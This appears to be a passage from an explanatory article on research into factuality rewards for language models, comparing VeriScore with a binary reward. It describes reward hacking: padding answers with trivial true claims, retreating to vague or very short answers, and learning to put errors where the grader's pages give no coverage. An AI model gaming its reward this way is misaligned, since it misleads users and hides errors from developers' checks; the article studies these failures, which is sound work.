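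### How models exploit the rewards

The model trained with VeriScore lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval because it found ways to raise its reward without writing better answers. It added true but irrelevant statements and replaced specific details with general remarks that were almost certain to be true. An answer with 6 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.6, and adding 10 trivial true claims raises this to 16 out of 20, or 0.8. Under the binary rule, this padding doesn't raise the reward, because the original errors remain. FactGRPO, which Amatya and colleagues studied, had the same weakness as VeriScore.

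The binary reward creates the opposite incentive, to say as little as possible. In one experiment with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. But the Qwen3-8B model in the table was trained with 0.001, so the right weight seems to depend on the model.

Grader mistakes strengthen this incentive, because even a low error rate per claim can penalise long, correct answers. As a rough approximation, if the grader wrongly marks 1% of true claims as contradicted, an entirely correct answer with 5 claims earns the reward 95% of the time (0.99⁵), but one with 20 claims earns it only 82% of the time.

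Qwen3-8B's biographies got much shorter, from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped claims that were wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a yes-or-no reward is enough. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail with a cut-off of 0.5 still made answers worse, and so did asking Qwen3-32B to rate each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. They conclude that the method works because it combines a single verdict on the whole answer with a reward that gives no partial credit. Training was also two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because the method skips extracting claims.

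The evidence that the binary reward preserves other skills is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers stopped training when a model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten general-ability tests, then reported results on those same tests. They also stopped the VeriScore training at 1,000 steps, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000.

The reward also can't penalise errors on points the stored pages don't cover, so a model could learn to make its errors on those points. The final tests would have caught some of these errors, because they used different graders and, for long answers, counted a claim as wrong unless the evidence supported it. Error rates still fell on those tests. But a grader that catches 90% of a model's errors before training may catch a smaller share afterwards, because training removes the errors the grader detects and leaves the rest. To correct the measured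 error rate, a developer therefore needs to estimate s again on the trained model's answers.
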